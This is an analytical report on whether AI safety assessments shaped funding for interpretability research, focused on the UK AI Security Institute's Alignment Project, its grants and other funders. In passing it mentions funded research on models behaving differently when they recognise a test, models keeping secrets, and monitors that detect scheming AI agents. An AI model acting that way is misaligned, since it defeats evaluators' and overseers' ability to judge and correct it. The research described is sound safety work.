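The three assessments probably had little effect on how much public money went to interpretability. An effect would be easiest to find in the UK, where the AI Security Institute published its research agenda and then led a fund, now worth £27 million, that invited proposals on some of the same problems. But the institute's staff were already working on those problems before the agenda came out. Of the fund's 60 projects, nine are checked below, and none of those is clearly about interpretability.

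### The Alignment Project's budget

The UK government launched the fund, the Alignment Project, on 30 July 2025 with more than £15 million. The institute's partners included the British public funders UK Research and Innovation and ARIA, as well as the Canadian AI Safety Institute and the Canadian research body CIFAR. Amazon Web Services (AWS), Anthropic, Schmidt Sciences, Halcyon Futures and the Safe AI Fund also backed it. Researchers could apply for up to £1 million per project. According to Tech.eu's *UK’s AISI launches coalition to protect against advanced AI* (2025), the Project also offered £5 million in AWS cloud credits and investment for startups working on alignment.

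The budget was too small to fund all the good proposals. UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* promised decisions by 19 November, but on 27 November Irving (2025), the institute's chief scientist, was still looking for money. About 100 of more than 800 applications were very promising, leaving a funding gap of £13 million to £17 million. In February 2026, UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* announced 60 awards and another £12 million, bringing the total to £27 million. The new partners were OpenAI, Microsoft, Australia's AI Safety Institute, the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, Sympatico Ventures and Renaissance Philanthropy.

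Governments provided at most £21.4 million of this, because OpenAI gave £5.6 million, or 21% of the total. The public share is lower if the total includes money from the other companies and philanthropic funders, but the announcement gives no amounts for them.

It is also unclear how much of the £27 million went to the 60 projects. In February, the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development* described the money as available, while a later page, UK AISI's *The Alignment Project*, describes it as awarded. If the 60 projects received all of it, the average grant was £450,000. Irving's figures suggest a lower average of £280,000 to £320,000, if the original £15 million and the missing £13 million to £17 million would together have paid for about 100 projects. The winners may have asked for more than the other applicants, or some of the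 £27 million may have been for something else, such as computing.

In February the government expected a second round that summer. By August the institute had closed applications and thought it was unlikely to run a similar programme in 2026, although it expected to offer other academic grants.

### How many grants went to interpretability?

For this count, an interpretability project is one that mainly aims to explain a model's internal workings or to develop or test a white-box method. A project that might use such a method for another purpose is a doubtful case.

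Grants have to be classified by project rather than by the researcher's reputation. In 2022, the philanthropic funder Open Philanthropy recommended funding for the Stanford researcher Surya Ganguli, and Good Ventures' *Funding for AI Alignment Projects Working With Deep Learning Systems* (2022) lists Ganguli under interpretability. Ganguli's Alignment Project grant, shared with Eva Silverstein, is for making the results of training more predictable, which is a different subject.

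The partial count below covers nine projects. UK AISI, which has the full list of awardees, described three of them in its announcement. The other six appear in Stanford MS&E's *MS&E faculty among AI Alignment Project awardees*, Toulouse School of Economics' *Congratulations to Alex Smolin!* (2026), ELLIS Institute Tübingen's *ELLIS Institute PIs supported by UK government to research AI safety* (2026) and a news item by Amii (2026), a Canadian AI institute.

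| Recipients | Subject | Mainly interpretability? |
|---|---|---|
| LawZero | An AI system whose reasoning people can inspect more easily | Doubtful |
| Bergemann, Morris and colleagues | The economics of rules, incentives and information for AI | No |
| Silverstein and Ganguli | More predictable training | No |
| Abdelnabi, Andriushchenko and Geiping | Models' awareness of being tested | Doubtful |
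| Van Roy | A mathematical model of how training produces misaligned systems | No |
| Duchi, Van Roy and Johari | The data that AI agents need to reflect people's honest preferences | No |
| Smolin and Dworczak | The design of interactions between people and AI | No |
| Kong and Jiang (two projects) | Trustworthy and secure AI | Unclassified |

In LawZero's system, one component would propose hypotheses and another would check them, and they would communicate in ordinary language to keep the reasoning transparent. This is closer to a readable chain of thought than to the study of a network's activations, so it doesn't count as interpretability research under a strict definition.

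The project on test awareness is harder to classify. Its researchers could learn a lot by changing the wording of tests, which is a black-box method, but they could also look for the model's internal representation of being tested. The Alignment Project's call for proposals lists test awareness under interpretability and cites earlier work in which Abdelnabi and a colleague altered such a representation. The grant pays for five people full time for two years, so they may well use both approaches.

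Excluding the two unclassified projects, a strict count finds no interpretability projects among the remaining seven, and a generous count finds two (29%). Neither figure is a reliable estimate for the whole fund. Only five of the nine projects fall outside interpretability on both counts, so the true number among all 60 could be anywhere from 0 to 55.

A calculation can narrow this range if the seven projects were a random sample. Suppose 20 of the 60 projects were about interpretability. The chance that seven projects drawn at random would include none of the 20 is

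(40/60) × (39/59) × (38/58) × … × (34/54) ≈ 5%

If only 12 of the 60 were about interpretability, the chance would be about 19%. On the strict count, interpretability probably did not dominate the awards, but a fifth of them could still have been about it. Even this is uncertain, because the sample was not random. The institute chose its three examples to show the range of its portfolio, and the other six are projects that universities and institutes publicised.

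The share of money going to interpretability would be uncertain even with a complete count of grants, because it depends on the amount of each award. Grants ranged from £50,000 to £1 million, so ten interpretability grants could have totalled anywhere from £0.5 million to £10 million, or 2% to 37% of £27 million.

### From the agenda to the awards

The connection between the institute's agenda and its call for proposals is well documented. They came out less than three months apart, and both include the problem of eliciting bad contexts, which the institute's own researchers had defined. In a post introducing the call, UK AISI said that much of the variation in detail between topics reflected what its alignment and control teams, or their collaborators, had worked on, which was why many of the questions concerned debate and scalable oversight. It warned applicants not to take the amount of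 detail as a sign of importance.

There is less evidence that the call determined what the institute funded. UK AISI's *Our priority research areas* welcomed proposals on problems outside its list and directed applicants to other lists, such as those from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Redwood Research, a non-profit. It did not mention the Singapore Consensus, which had set out research priorities for the whole field less than three months earlier.

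The institute's staff first assessed each application for relevance, feasibility, innovation, actionability and the team's ability. A judgement about the maturity of interpretability could have raised some of these scores and lowered others. For example, reviewers might have marked a proposal to trace a frontier model's circuits down for feasibility or up for innovation.

The institute could also shape the research after shortlisting applicants. Each of the 101 shortlisted applicants worked with its staff for about four weeks to improve the research plan, the budget and the case for the project's impact. A staff member who doubted that sparse autoencoders were useful could have persuaded an applicant working on interpretability to add a comparison with simple probes. In that case, the institute's views would have changed the project but not the amount spent on interpretability.

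The award for research on test awareness is the best candidate for a grant that resulted from the agenda. The agenda discussed models that behave differently when they recognise a test, the call included the question of how to detect and prevent test awareness, and the call cites papers by two of the three winners. But researchers who had already published on the subject would probably have written a strong proposal without any of these documents.

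The Report could also have influenced the fund through Yoshua Bengio, who chaired the Report and is one of the Alignment Project's seven expert advisers. UK AISI expected the advisers to guide the project's direction and research focus. Their published statements do not mention interpretability, and two of the advisers, Andrea Lincoln and Shafi Goldwasser, praise the search for provable guarantees instead. Bengio also founded LawZero, whose grant supports an attempt to build a more transparent system from the start. UK AISI says expert reviewers and a moderation board assessed the full proposals, and its account of the selection does not mention a role for the advisers.

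### Promising, immature or popular with applicants?

In its call, AISI cited both the promise and the immaturity of interpretability as reasons to fund it. It wrote that interpretability "may be crucial" for understanding more sophisticated models, and that current techniques may not work on them. These reasons support each other, since a funder has little reason to pay for research that is hopeless or already finished.

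*The Alignment Project Research Agenda*, AISI's online version of the call, gives as another reason that AISI deliberately chose areas it thought the AI safety community "currently underrates". This is a strange description of interpretability, on which the interim International AI Safety Report had counted thousands of papers. It better fits particular questions within the field. Under three of its four interpretability topics, AISI separated established questions from those on which it knew of no earlier work, and seven of the 17 questions were in the second group. One is whether training a model to keep a secret also makes the secret easier to find with white-box methods.

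The number of interpretability grants also depended on how many interpretability researchers applied. UK AISI funded 60 of about 800 applications, or 7.5%. If 120 applications were about interpretability, the same success rate would have produced nine grants. More than nine would suggest that reviewers favoured the field, and fewer would suggest that they were sceptical of it or that the proposals were weaker. UK AISI's announcement does not break down the applications by subject, so it does not show how much the number of grants depended on reviewers and how much on applicants.

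Of these explanations, the institute's documents best support the idea that it saw interpretability as important but unfinished. This explains why the call included the subject, but not how much money the subject received.

### Other public funders

Canadian public money supported research selected by the British-led Alignment Project. Amii reports that the coalition chose to fund projects by four Canadian researchers, and that the money for the two Amii projects came from CIFAR's Canadian AI Safety Institute Research Program. This is cooperation between governments, but it is not evidence that Canada's funders were responding to the Report or the Consensus.

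Australia's AI Safety Institute joined the Alignment Project in February 2026. No Japanese, EU or Singaporean body appears among the backers of the project, the largest public fund discussed here, even though Singapore's government convened the Consensus. The UK, Canada, Japan and the EU were among those that agreed at the Seoul summit in May 2024 to form a network of AI safety institutes, as Tech.eu noted, but the network was for sharing research and standards, not for pooling research budgets. Singapore, Japan and the EU may still pay for interpretability through their own research programmes.

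The descriptions of two other UK grant programmes do not mention interpretability. UK AISI's *Grants* describes the Challenge Fund, which opened in March 2025, two months before the agenda came out, and offers £50,000 to £200,000 per project. The fund's examples of suitable subjects are cyberattacks and the misuse of AI, and applicants should propose research that would not happen without the grant. The institute's first grant programme, which concerns society's resilience to AI risks, selected 20 projects.

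ARIA funds a different approach to safety. The teams in its Safeguarded AI programme, described in *Funded projects*, include specialists in formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a system behaves as specified. The Report had found such proofs impractical so far for general-purpose AI, so ARIA's investment shows that a public funder may support a method that is still far from practical use. A finding that interpretability was immature need not have discouraged funders either.

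The 2026 Singapore Consensus aims to inform research funding, but no funder appears to have said publicly that it did. It came out in July, five months after the Alignment Project announced its awards, and there was no second round that summer for it to influence. The Report and the first Consensus came out early enough to have influenced the round that was held. However, the call's page on interpretability cites many research papers but neither assessment, and neither UK AISI's announcement of the awards nor the government's press release mentions them.

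The Trump administration's action plan called for interpretability research without citing the assessments. The British fund opened about a week later, according to Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project*. The two governments supported similar research at almost the same time, which wide interest in the subject explains better than any one document does.

### Philanthropic and company money

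Open Philanthropy was funding interpretability before any of the assessments existed. In 2022, two years before the interim Report, it recommended a total of $16.6 million in funding, and Good Ventures lists interpretability as one of the research directions. The interpretability recipients included David Bau, Ruth Fong and Roger Grosse, all at universities. At least one large funder therefore did not need an official assessment to persuade it to support the subject.

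The publication Transformer estimates that Open Philanthropy, its main funder, funded about $12 million of technical alignment and oversight research in 2024. The Alignment Project started with roughly $20 million and grew to $36 million, at about $1.35 to the pound. This was a substantial addition to the field's funding, but the comparison overstates its relative size because the Open Philanthropy figure covers one year and at least one of the Alignment Project's grants covers two.

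Philanthropic spending has since grown much faster. Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* reports that the alignment research organisation will receive $108 million from the funder, previously named Open Philanthropy, and another $52 million if it hires successfully and needs the computing power. The $108 million alone is three times the Alignment Project's whole budget.

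Resolution's initial scientific leaders include Irving. It focuses on theory because its founders thought that alignment research had no large organisation devoted to it. The grant is therefore not a large new source of money for interpretability in general, though some of the theory may be useful to the field.

AI companies also pay for outside research. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, announced more than $5 million for 11 recipients of its AI Safety Fund. Its *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* lists a project by Apollo Research to build black-box monitors that detect scheming by AI agents. This fits the experimental evidence that black-box methods are often competitive, but one project is weak evidence of what the companies behind the fund prefer.

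Companies' spending on their own interpretability teams is harder to compare, because developers rarely publish separate budgets for them. OpenAI contributed £5.6 million to the Alignment Project, but that figure does not measure its internal research spending. The public share of all spending on interpretability is therefore unknown.

### Funding without the assessments

The British call would probably have included interpretability even if the Report and the Consensus had never existed. Irving, Bloom and Korbak described the problem of eliciting bad contexts in the same month the first full edition of the Report came out, four months before the first Consensus. The institute also had specialists in white-box methods who could judge the research literature for themselves.

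The institute's agenda is a harder case, because the people behind it also helped to design the fund. Without the agenda, they would probably have asked outside researchers much the same questions. If the institute had employed people less interested in interpretability, the call might have looked quite different. The staff's judgement therefore probably mattered more than their decision to publish it.

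Publishing the agenda may have helped attract money, as the institute had hoped. Other organisations added £12 million to the Alignment Project, but Irving based his November 2025 appeal on the number of promising applications. OpenAI said it contributed because independent teams should test different assumptions and approaches, which is an argument for funding a varied portfolio rather than interpretability in particular.

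It is much less certain that the same interpretability projects would have won, or that the field would have received the same amount. If 12 of the 60 projects were about interpretability and each received the average of £450,000, their grants came to £5.4 million. Even if all of that money was due to the assessments, it would be about $7 million, less than a twentieth of the full grant to Resolution.

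The assessments could also have reduced spending on interpretability by making reviewers more sceptical, but the timing makes a large effect unlikely. The Report's harshest judgement, that interpretability is "rarely competitive" in practice, was published in February 2026, the same month the institute announced its awards. Reviewers assessed proposals in the autumn of 2025, when the latest edition was still the one from January 2025, which left out the comparison with simpler techniques.
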